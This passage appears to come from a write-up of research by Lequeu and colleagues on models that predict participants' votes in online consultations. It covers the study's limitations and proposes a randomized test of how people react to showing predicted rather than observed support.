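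With more votes from each participant, the models predicted individual votes better and misjudged the worst-served group by less, but their results on the approval test and the stability of the camps hardly improved. Lequeu and colleagues worked with completed consultations, so they could not observe how participants would have reacted to the altered figures. A platform could test this by randomly assigning participants to see either the support among people who voted or the predicted support, then asking them privately for their own views.
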